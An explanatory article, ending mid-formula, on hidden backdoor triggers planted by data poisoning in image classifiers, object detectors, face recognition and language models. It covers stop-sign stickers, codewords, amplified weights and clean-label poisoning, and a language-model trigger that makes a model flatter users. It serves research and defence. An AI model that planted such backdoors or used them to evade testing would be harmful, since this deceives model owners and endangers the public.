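# Hidden triggers planted by data poisoning in image classifiers and language models

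## How a hidden trigger gets into a trained model

A backdoor in a model is a link, learned in training, between a trigger and an output that an attacker chose. The trigger is a feature the attacker can add to an input, such as a sticker in an image or an odd word in a message. The model gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything. For example, a driving system can misread a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it as a speed limit sign, or a moderation filter can pass a threat that contains a codeword, which is a text trigger that looks meaningless or innocent to everyone but the attacker.

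Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they alter some of the examples the model learns from or add new ones. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) traces the method in deep learning back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the source of the stop-sign case.

### Classifiers, labels and loss

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for instance photographs into "stop sign", "speed limit" and "warning". An example's label is the class recorded for it, usually by a human annotator. A classifier contains numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which class an input receives. There are a handful of these in the simplest classifiers and billions in a large language model.

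Training sets the classifier's weights automatically, starting from more or less arbitrary values and using a collection of labelled examples. For each example, a formula called the training loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits the label. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the labelled class a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly that way. This is called a gradient step, and training consists of thousands or millions of them.

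Fine-tuning applies the same training process to a model that has already learned general features of images or of English, using a smaller dataset for a particular task. Whether training from scratch or fine-tuning, the developer normally keeps some labelled examples out of training and counts how many the finished classifier gets right.

### What the attacker adds, and how to measure the result

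In the standard case, a poisoned example is an ordinary example with two changes. The attacker adds the trigger to the input, and attaches the target label, the class that triggered inputs are supposed to receive. (In clean-label poisoning, a harder variant, every label stays correct.) Write x for an ordinary input and y for its label, x + t for an input with the trigger added, and T for the target label. The loss on the whole dataset then splits into two sums:

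L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(f(x + t), T) over the poisoned examples

Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The same split appears in work on images, such as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), by Li, Koren and colleagues, and in work on text, such as *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). The training program receives all the examples together, not split into clean and poisoned, and lowers the total loss. Because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, a flexible enough classifier can make both sums small at once.

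The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 100 among 10,000 is 1%. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, which some papers on text call the label flip rate, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the target. This is sensible because the attacker has not succeeded when a filter labels a harmless message as harmless, even if the message contains the trigger.

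An attacker wants the poisoning rate low and the other two numbers high. The poisoning rate matters because people may look at the data. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) points out that reading a few random examples can expose a heavily poisoned set. At a rate of 10%, about one example in ten is poisoned, while at 0.1% a reader would have to check about a thousand examples to expect to find one.

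### A threat filter with a codeword

A simple example is a filter that estimates the probability that a message is a threat using logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Each word has a weight. The filter adds the weights of the words in the message to a constant called the bias, which gives a score s. It then converts the score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 50%.

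Suppose that training on clean data has produced a bias of −1, a weight of +2.5 for "bomb" and one of +0.5 for "tonight", with all other words near zero. A message that contains both words scores −1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the filter gives an 88% probability of a threat. Adding a codeword with a weight of −6 lowers the score to −4 and the probability to 1.8%, even though the weights of "bomb" and "tonight" have not changed.

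The −6 comes out of ordinary training. For logistic regression, one gradient step on one example changes the weight of each word in it by

−η (p − y)

where η is the step size, p is the filter's current probability of a threat, and y is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless message. Words that are absent from the example do not move. Every example with the codeword carries the label "harmless", so y is 0 and the change is −ηp. Since p is always above zero, each of these steps pushes the codeword's weight down.

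Training on the poisoned messages also lowers the weights of "bomb" and "tonight". But those words also occur in correctly labeled threats, where y is 1 and training raises their weights, and at a low poisoning rate the correctly labeled examples far outnumber the poisoned ones. The codeword occurs only in poisoned messages, so no other examples raise its weight again.

| Weight of the codeword | Score of the message | Probability of a threat |
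|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| −2 | 0 | 50% |
| −4 | −2 | 12% |
| −6 | −4 | 1.8% |

The last column also gives the size of the next step, as a fraction of η. This size shrinks as the filter fits the poisoned examples better. With η set to 1 and the other weights held fixed, the score falls below zero in three steps but takes about sixty to reach −4. If training never stopped, the weight would keep falling, but more and more slowly.

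In practice something usually stops it. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, a technique called regularisation. With a penalty of (λ/2)w² on the codeword's weight w and a poisoning rate of 1%, the weight settles where the two pressures balance, at 0.01 × p = λ × |w|. A light penalty, λ = 0.00003, gives the −6 of the example. A heavy one, λ = 0.01, stalls the codeword at about −0.8, and the message still gets a 77% probability of being a threat. (Again the other weights stay fixed, which flatters the heavy penalty, since it would shrink "bomb" as well.)

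In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) saw both effects in real classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten sevens from ones, using a small patch in the lower right corner of the image as the trigger. The poisoned classifier's weights were large in just that corner. Strongly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor slowly. With some settings, clean accuracy stayed high while the backdoor mostly failed, but a larger or more visible trigger narrowed the range of settings where this happened.

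The arithmetic is also why attackers like rare words. If the attacker had picked "tomorrow" as the codeword, honest threats containing it would keep pushing its weight back up. Li and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning BERT, a widely used language model, to classify film reviews. The poisoning rate needed for a 90% attack success rate rose almost linearly with the share of reviews that contained the trigger word.

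A trigger can also be too strong in training. Suppose the poisoned messages repeat the codeword ten times and the filter counts repetitions. Under the light penalty above, the codeword's weight settles near −1, because even a small weight, counted ten times, is enough to fit the poisoned messages. If the attacker later uses the word only once, the probability is 73% and the filter catches the message. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for regularised linear models in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. For a fixed trigger strength at test time, attack success rises to a peak and then declines as the strength used in training increases. They found the same curve in a deep image network at a poisoning rate of 5%.

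### Why a test on clean data comes back normal

In the threat filter, no number of clean test messages can reveal anything about the codeword's weight. The weight adds nothing to the score of a message that lacks the codeword, so every clean message gets the same probability whether the weight is −6, −600 or zero.

The poison's side effect on the other weights could show up on clean data, but it tends to be tiny. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this for an idealised two-class problem with normally distributed data. The poison shifts the margins of the two classes by opposite amounts, which cancel to first order, so the change in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned share. Cutting that share to a tenth cuts the change in accuracy to about a hundredth. Experiments broadly agree, and *Backdoor attacks in text classification* (Eralp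 and Gürsoy, 2026) reports high attack success with accuracy preserved on clean text.

To find the backdoor, a tester would have to guess the trigger and include it in a test input. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. Khilar also poisoned part of the data so that the models would agree with the user whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The attacker's target here is a kind of answer, because language models write answers instead of choosing a label. The backdoors that worked had an attack success rate near 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. The tokeniser, which cuts text into the units that the model reads, splits the trigger into four units from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences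 of that length.

### The same shortcut in deep networks

A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which computes new features from those of the layer before. Only the last step, which turns a weighted sum of features into probabilities, resembles the threat filter. The network therefore has no single weight for a codeword, but training can build a feature that responds to the trigger and connect it strongly to the target label. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that were active only when the sticker was there.

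Models also learn shortcuts when nobody attacks them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. Image classifiers recognise cows by the grass around them, and miss a cow on a beach. A pneumonia detector learned to identify the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants on purpose, and it is unusually reliable because the trigger predicts the target label every time.

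A model learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. A plausible reason, given in *BackdoorBench* (2024), is that all poisoned examples push the model toward one class, so their gradient steps point in similar directions and add up, while clean examples push it toward many classes. The link is also simple enough for a very small network to learn. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a two-layer branch to a much deeper image classifier and trained the two together on poisoned data. Early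 in training, the branch had a higher attack success rate and lower accuracy on clean images than the deeper classifier.

Depth does change how much poison and how strong a trigger an attack needs. Seddik and Seddik compared a linear model with a single neuron that can adapt a feature to the data. The neuron's extra term is exactly zero without poison and detects the trigger once poison is added. If the number of poisoned examples is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times stronger to work as well on the linear model, but only about three times stronger on the neuron. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time against the neuron and 15% against the linear model. One neuron with an idealised feature is much simpler than a modern network, but a small image network in the same paper showed a gap in the same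 direction.

The feature a deep network learns may not exactly match the attacker's trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region in the network's internal feature space where every input receives the target label. The original trigger moves inputs into that region, but other patterns can too.

A backdoor can also reuse parts of the model that have other jobs. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose makers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor in which a sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French or German. The models detected the trigger within the first quarter of their layers. Some of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that then carried the signal also handle ordinary French and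 German. Of the ten most important heads for each job, between three and six were the same. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the signal then passes through the middle layers of these models in a form that ordinary probes for language miss, and that the last layer turns it into French words. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

If every unpoisoned message that mentions a pub quiz happens to be harmless, the threat filter will learn a negative weight for "quiz" by the same steps as it would learn a planted trigger, even with no attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about what the clean data look like.

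### Three ways in

An attacker must intervene before or during training, or between training and use. The survey by Li and colleagues orders these possibilities by how much control shifts from the victim to the attacker.

Poisoning the training data requires the least access of any method. Developers collect text and images from the web or reuse datasets that others compiled, and an attacker who can write to those sources can add poisoned examples without knowing anything about the model. The developers still run the training and can, in principle, inspect every example.

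A company that outsources training sends its data and a description of the network to a cloud provider and gets finished weights back. A dishonest provider can poison the data, alter the training settings or edit the weights directly. The client would naturally check the model's accuracy on examples held back from the provider, but a backdoored model passes this test because the examples don't contain the trigger.

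A victim who downloads a model's weights never sees the original training. The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor. This is called weight poisoning when the attacker plans for others to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. In the threat filter, if the new examples never contain the codeword, no gradient step changes its weight, which stays at −6 apart from any slow shrinkage under a penalty. The attack depends on people using third-party models, which is common. In a survey of practitioners in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said that they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said that they use no such models.

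### What a planted trigger is not

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit a weakness that honest training left in the model. Anyone can look for such weaknesses, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) stresses that using a backdoor requires a secret that only the attacker and the attacker's friends hold.

Prompt injection happens while a language model is in use. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, and the model follows them without any change to its weights.

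An attacker's wrong labels are all on examples containing the same word, so their effects on the model's weights add up during training. Accidental labelling errors sometimes outnumber the wrong labels an attacker would risk adding, but they are usually scattered across examples with nothing in common, so their effects on any one weight largely cancel.

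## Road signs misread when a sticker is present

Gu and colleagues began their BadNets study with handwritten digit recognition, where a backdoor could do no harm. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digit images, and a network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly when trained on clean data. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image, so the trigger could not appear by accident.

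The experiment covered all 90 ways to pair one of the ten digits with a wrong label. Each run added poisoned copies of some training images to the data. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. At most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label, and this highest failure rate occurred when the attack tried to make the network read a 1 as a 5.

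In a harder version, the pixel made the network add one to the digit, so it read a marked 3 as a 4 and a marked 4 as a 5. A linear classifier like the threat filter could not do this for every digit, because the pixel would change the class scores by the same amounts whatever the digit was. The network has to recognise the digit and then change the answer. Its average error was 0.56% on marked images and 0.48% on clean ones, where the network trained without poisoned data had an error of 0.50%.

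The attack worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, which is a high share by the standards of later work. For some digit pairs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings to get the network to learn the backdoor. An attacker who could only add images to someone else's dataset could not do this.

### Stickers on stop signs

The road-sign system was an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object in a picture and gives the box a class and a confidence score. It used Faster R-CNN, a common design at the time. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 pictures of US roads, with the signs sorted into three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

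Gu and colleagues made three backdoored versions, each with its own sticker: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The stickers were about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted them into the training pictures digitally, scaling each one to its sign, and labelled the marked stop signs "speed limit". They could not tilt the stickers to match the angle of the sign, because the dataset did not record it.

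| | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean accuracy, speed limits | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

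Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell in all three backdoored versions, and with the bomb sticker it fell 12 points to 76.3%. The averages don't make this drop obvious. A client who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would have needed a detector without the backdoor to know that 76.3% is low. Clients who outsource training usually don't have one.

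A second attack gave marked signs of every class a random wrong label. The detector backdoored with the yellow square classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. The detector without a backdoor classified 82.0% of signs with the same sticker correctly, down from 90.0% of clean ones. Covering part of a sign therefore lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points by itself, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

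All of these stickers existed only in image files. For a test outside the computer, Gu and colleagues stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around, and took the note off afterwards.)

### The neurons that respond to the sticker

To locate the backdoor, Gu and colleagues recorded how active each neuron was in the last convolutional layer, where the network finishes extracting visual features. They averaged each neuron's activity over clean pictures and over pictures with the sticker, then took the difference. Three groups of neurons responded only to the sticker, while all the others behaved the same with or without it.

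The digit network had something similar in its first layer, where a few filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) responded to the trigger. The road-sign detector had no such filters there. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network had to build its sticker detector over several layers, as it builds complex shapes from edges and patches of colour.

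They suggest that a buyer could inspect any parts of a network that never become active on clean test images. Other methods search for the trigger itself. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), for example, tries out candidate triggers on the finished model.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

In the last BadNets experiment, a victim downloads the backdoored US detector and adapts it to Swedish road signs, which come in five classes. The victim keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the three layers after them from scratch, using only clean Swedish pictures. This was a common way to reuse an image network.

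The detector built from the backdoored US model was 74.9% accurate on Swedish signs without the sticker, slightly better than the 72.7% of a detector built the same way from a US model without the backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other detector was still 70.2% accurate.

The backdoor survived because the sticker neurons are in the layers that the victim keeps. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons were active in the Swedish detector. Clean Swedish pictures don't activate these neurons, so training should leave the weights that connect them to the new layers close to their random starting values, just as an absent word keeps its weight in the threat filter. A sticker then adds something like noise to the class scores, which fits the general loss of accuracy in the experiment and means the attacker can no longer count on a particular wrong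 answer.

The attacker can amplify the noise, though. Before handing over the US detector, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker by a factor k.

| Swedish detector | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, signs with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
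| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

They single out an amplification factor of k = 20 as a good trade-off for the attacker and say it lowers clean accuracy by 3%. Their own table shows a larger drop, 4.4 points below the honest detector. Accuracy on marked signs is 25 points below the honest detector's, which is evidently the source of the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. Without amplification, that gap is less than 9 points. Clean accuracy presumably falls because the sticker neurons are somewhat active on clean pictures, and a large factor amplifies that activity too.

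A swapped model could go unnoticed. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular place to download such networks, which listed 39 models. Users can compare a downloaded file with its published hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but 22 of the linked pages gave no hash. One model's file did not match its hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. An innocent, unrecorded update probably caused the mismatch, but a malicious replacement would also have caused one.

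### Real signs and two answers at once

BadNets showed that a sticker can trigger a backdoor in a working sign detector. It is weak evidence about danger on the road, because the attacker ran the entire training, the detector recognized three classes of sign, and the physical test was a single photograph.

Researchers have since photographed many more signs. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, put triggers on real give-way and 80 km/h signs, which their backdoored detectors then labelled as 110 km/h. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, used that set of photographs to test four detectors. They trained the detectors on pictures of traffic signs with a small blue square pasted in, and labelled each marked sign as the attacker's class. This is essentially the stop-sign attack of 2017. On digital test pictures,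 with the square in a fixed position, the detectors assigned the attacker's class to 93% to 97% of the marked signs. Most of the effect carried over to photographs of real marked signs, where the figure was 80% to 94%.

They also counted cases, mostly ignored in earlier work, where the detector draws two boxes around one sign and gives each a different class. The usual attack success rate counts such a sign as a success if one box has the attacker's class, even if the other box is correct. The table gives both counts for the real signs, first for relabelling alone and then for an improved attack.

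| Detector | Relabelling: attacker's class found | Relabelling: true class still found | Improved attack: attacker's class found | Improved attack: true class still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 89.8% | 26.8% |
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 44.4% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 67.7% | 30.9% |

Faster R-CNN must have assigned both classes to at least 93% of the real signs. A car's response to a sign labelled both "give way" and "110 km/h" depends on the rest of its software, and a simple rule such as obeying the stricter sign would defeat the attack. The 2017 detector was also a Faster R-CNN. Its 1.3% accuracy on randomly relabelled signs suggests that it had mostly stopped outputting the correct class, but this depends on how the accuracy count treated a second box.

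Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference between detectors to how each one matches boxes to objects during training. They say Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several boxes to the same object, while DINO and YOLOv5 match only one, so the poisoned label applies to a single prediction and tends to replace the true class. Raising the poisoning rate to 100% did not stop Faster R-CNN and FCOS from producing double detections.

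The improved attack adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector still gives the true class a high confidence score in a box over a marked sign. This works well on Faster R-CNN, but only someone who controls the training program can do it. The generous 2017 assumption that the attacker has this control therefore matters for some detectors, where an attacker who can only alter the data would get a much weaker result. On YOLOv5, however, plain relabelling did better than the improved attack.

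The same penalty can make a detector fail to detect a marked sign at all. Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove this backdoor by fine-tuning the detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, but in most cases the detectors still failed to detect more than 40% of the marked signs.

### Distance, position and light

A sticker on a road sign appears larger in a car's camera image as the car approaches. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for DETR, a detector that relates every part of an image to every other part. They trained it with a trigger patch always in the top left corner of the picture. A 50 by 50 pixel patch worked on 87% of test pictures when it kept its training size and position, and noticeably less often when resized. When they tested smaller patches at 144 positions across the picture, the average success rate was only about 4%.

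To fix this, they varied the trigger during training. They photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into the training pictures at many sizes and positions, which made the backdoor far less dependent on where the mug appeared. The BadNets stickers already varied somewhat, since their position and size changed with each sign.

A visible sticker also affects every passing car until someone removes it. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used a heart drawn in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp turns it red, so the attacker can choose when to activate it. They backdoored two detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Depending on the version of the attack, the glowing heart made a model miss a sign, identify a blank sign as a stop sign, or read another sign as "stop".

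Each attack succeeded on at least 94% of 104 photographs taken from five metres away in fairly dim light. In brighter light, though still far below full sunshine, the success rate fell to between 84% and 90%. A separate test in sunny weather gave 91% to 96%, which is hard to reconcile with that trend unless the sign stood in shade. The success rate dropped sharply beyond 20 metres, but Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because cars act on a sign only once they are close. They tested only the recognition models, not a vehicle's whole driving system. Their attacker, like the one in BadNets, controls all of the training.

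### Triggers that are already on the street

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, give the attacker much less power: they can change only the labels, as a dishonest annotation company could, and not the images or the training. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. This already appears in 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, for a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues relabelled the people under the umbrellas as stop signs and fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, with the standard settings.

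They then filmed nine videos with people and umbrellas that were not in the training data. In the six videos where the umbrella stayed in place, the detectors misclassified the person in over 99% of frames on average, across changes in light, distance and viewing angle. When people moved the umbrella, the average was 97% to 98%.

This is a far lower poisoning rate than Dunnett and colleagues needed. In their tests, relabelling worked only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when they poisoned more than half of the pictures. The size of the trigger may explain part of the difference. An umbrella is often as wide as the person under it, while the blue square measured about a tenth of the sign's shorter side.

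Using an everyday scene as the trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone with an umbrella in the rain can set off the backdoor. An ordinary test set will also contain some people under umbrellas, so clean testing can reveal this trigger more easily than a secret sticker. However, the overall detection score fell by less than one point, and an owner would have to look at the umbrella pictures in particular to see why. The trigger's boundary was also imprecise, and in one video YOLOv8 misclassified the person in 11% of the frames where the umbrella was outside the range the attacker had defined.

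Other recent attacks also use ordinary objects. *Phantom* relies on objects interacting in a scene. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses T-shirts and hats that make a person disappear from the detector's output. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) targets the software that finds lane markings. Its trigger was a traffic cone in four real driving scenes and a patch of mud in 50 other real samples.

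*BadDreamer* (2026) plants the backdoor in a network that predicts what happens next, rather than one that recognises objects. Some experimental driving systems use such a network, called a world model, to predict the coming video frames from the last few, and a second network to plan the car's path from that prediction. The trigger is a delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned clips, the rider appears in the frames the world model receives but not in the frames it has to predict. The model learns to predict a clear road whenever such a rider is ahead, and the planner, which the attacker never touched, steers by that prediction. The attack has so far been tested on one driving system with one trigger, in experiments where the car's movements did not affect what it saw next.

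## Faces misidentified by their glasses, and poisoned pictures with correct labels

In most of the road-sign experiments, the attacker controlled the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add a few pictures to someone else's dataset, without seeing the other pictures or knowing which network the victim would train. In one of their examples, a dishonest employee at a company whose doors open by face recognition slips some pictures into the training data and later enters the building as somebody else.

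### Glasses as a key

Chen and colleagues used a public collection of about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. A network trained on the unpoisoned frames identified the right person in 97.8% of test pictures. They made the poisoned pictures by pasting the same glasses onto the faces of many different people and labelling every picture with the name of one target person. These labels are wrong, as in BadNets. The system accepted an answer only when its confidence exceeded 85%, so misidentifications with lower confidence did not count as successful attacks.

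With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, both for purple sunglasses and for black-framed reading glasses. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and other pairs of glasses never set off the backdoor. Although the poisoning rate was only about 0.01%, anyone who checked the pictures under the target's name would soon find other people wearing glasses. The collection has fewer than 470 pictures per person on average, so the poison would make up more than a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name.

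Chen and colleagues also pasted the glasses into the training pictures at 20% opacity, which makes them hard to notice, and tested with fully visible glasses. For the purple sunglasses, 57 pictures were still enough. With large black frames the success rate was only 7%, perhaps because frames cover less of the face around the eyes. With 577 pictures, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

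The attack had mixed results with real glasses. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. To test one friend, they poisoned the data with the 20 photographs of the other four plus up to 180 digitally edited pictures. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures made the network misidentify two of the friends in every photograph. For the other three, the attack's success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. The attack worked less well with reading glasses. With 80 poisoned pictures, its success rate was at least 20% for every friend, which can mean only one photograph out of five.

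*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger test, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven everyday objects as triggers. The researchers fine-tuned three face-recognition networks on data in which a quarter of the pictures were poisoned. With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. With earrings, it succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time, and one network's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 63%.

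The earrings failed because people wear them at the edge of the face, and the networks rely mostly on the middle. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, the rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81%. They also found that pasting sunglasses into the training pictures was enough to create a backdoor that real sunglasses triggered, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed a mixture of real and edited pictures.

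Wenger and colleagues put the necessary poisoning rate at 15% to 25%, more than a thousand times the rate in the 2017 experiment. But they had only about 430 clean training pictures, so these rates correspond to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned pictures, which is similar to the number in the 2017 experiment.

### Poisoning one picture with a correct label

Wrong labels can give an attacker away. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted 100 mislabelled pictures among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. They then used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean pictures to find the training pictures whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 included about 20 of the planted pictures, which a person could see at a glance were mislabelled.

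Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to poison a classifier using only correctly labeled pictures. The attacker picks one existing picture and makes the classifier misclassify that picture without altering it, while all other pictures keep their class. The attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger, but later backdoor attacks borrowed its method.

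In the main experiment, the classifier tells dogs from fish, and the chosen picture, c, shows a fish. The victim downloads a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. The attacker needs a copy of the same network, which is often public, but not the victim's data. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, b.
2. The attacker runs both pictures through the network and reads off their features, the 2,048 numbers that the last layer receives as its input. These are written f(c) and f(b).
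3. A program changes the dog picture's pixels slightly so that its features move toward those of the fish, then moves the pixels part of the way back toward the original dog. It repeats this up to 1,000 times.
4. The attacker leaves the result where the victim will collect it. Whoever labels it sees a dog and writes "dog".

The program is looking for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(c)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

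The first term is the squared distance to the fish in feature space, and the second is the squared distance to the dog in pixels. The constant β sets how much a natural appearance matters. Both terms can be small at once because a very small change to a network's input can greatly change its features. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness.

The chosen fish then changes class because the last layer is linear. If w stands for its weights and p for the finished poison, the scores of the two pictures can differ by at most

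|s(c) − s(p)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(c) − f(p)‖

Training pushes the score of p to the "dog" side because p is labeled "dog". If the features of p and the fish are close enough, the fish's score has to move to that side too. Shafahi and colleagues found that one poisoned picture rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average.

They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target picture and one poisoned picture among 1,801 training pictures. It succeeded every time, and accuracy on the other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The success rate was perfect partly because the last layer had more weights than there were training examples, so it could always fit the poisoned picture, however odd its features were.

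The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network, because f then changes. In a test on CIFAR-10, the early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned picture from the chosen one, so the features of the two pictures moved apart and the boundary stayed where it was. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original and overlaid with a copy of the chosen picture at 30% opacity. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog, and 53% of the time for an aeroplane as a frog.

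### Correct labels and a trigger

Turner and colleagues found that the obvious way to build a clean-label backdoor, adding the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class, barely works. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. As in the threat filter, training steps are tiny on examples that the model already gets right, so a network that recognises the bird in a picture tends to learn little from the sticker in the corner.

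Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly toward another class. The other, which worked better, made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. People still saw a bird, so the label stayed correct, but the trigger was now the easiest clue for the network to use. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the loss on those pictures remained high throughout training, which confirms that the network relied on the trigger.

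With 75 such pictures, 0.15% of the dataset, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. But the trigger was a conspicuous black-and-white pattern, and the random flips and crops that developers routinely apply to training pictures made it almost useless. A fainter pattern in all four corners solved both problems but required at least 300 poisoned pictures. When the attacker used the pattern at full strength on the finished model, the success rate rose to nearly 100% in every case where the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time.

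Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether by applying the Poison Frogs method to it. Suppose the attacker wants unicycles with a small coloured patch to pass as partridges. The attacker starts from a partridge picture, d, and alters it until its features resemble those of a unicycle with the patch, s + t. The poisoned picture z minimises

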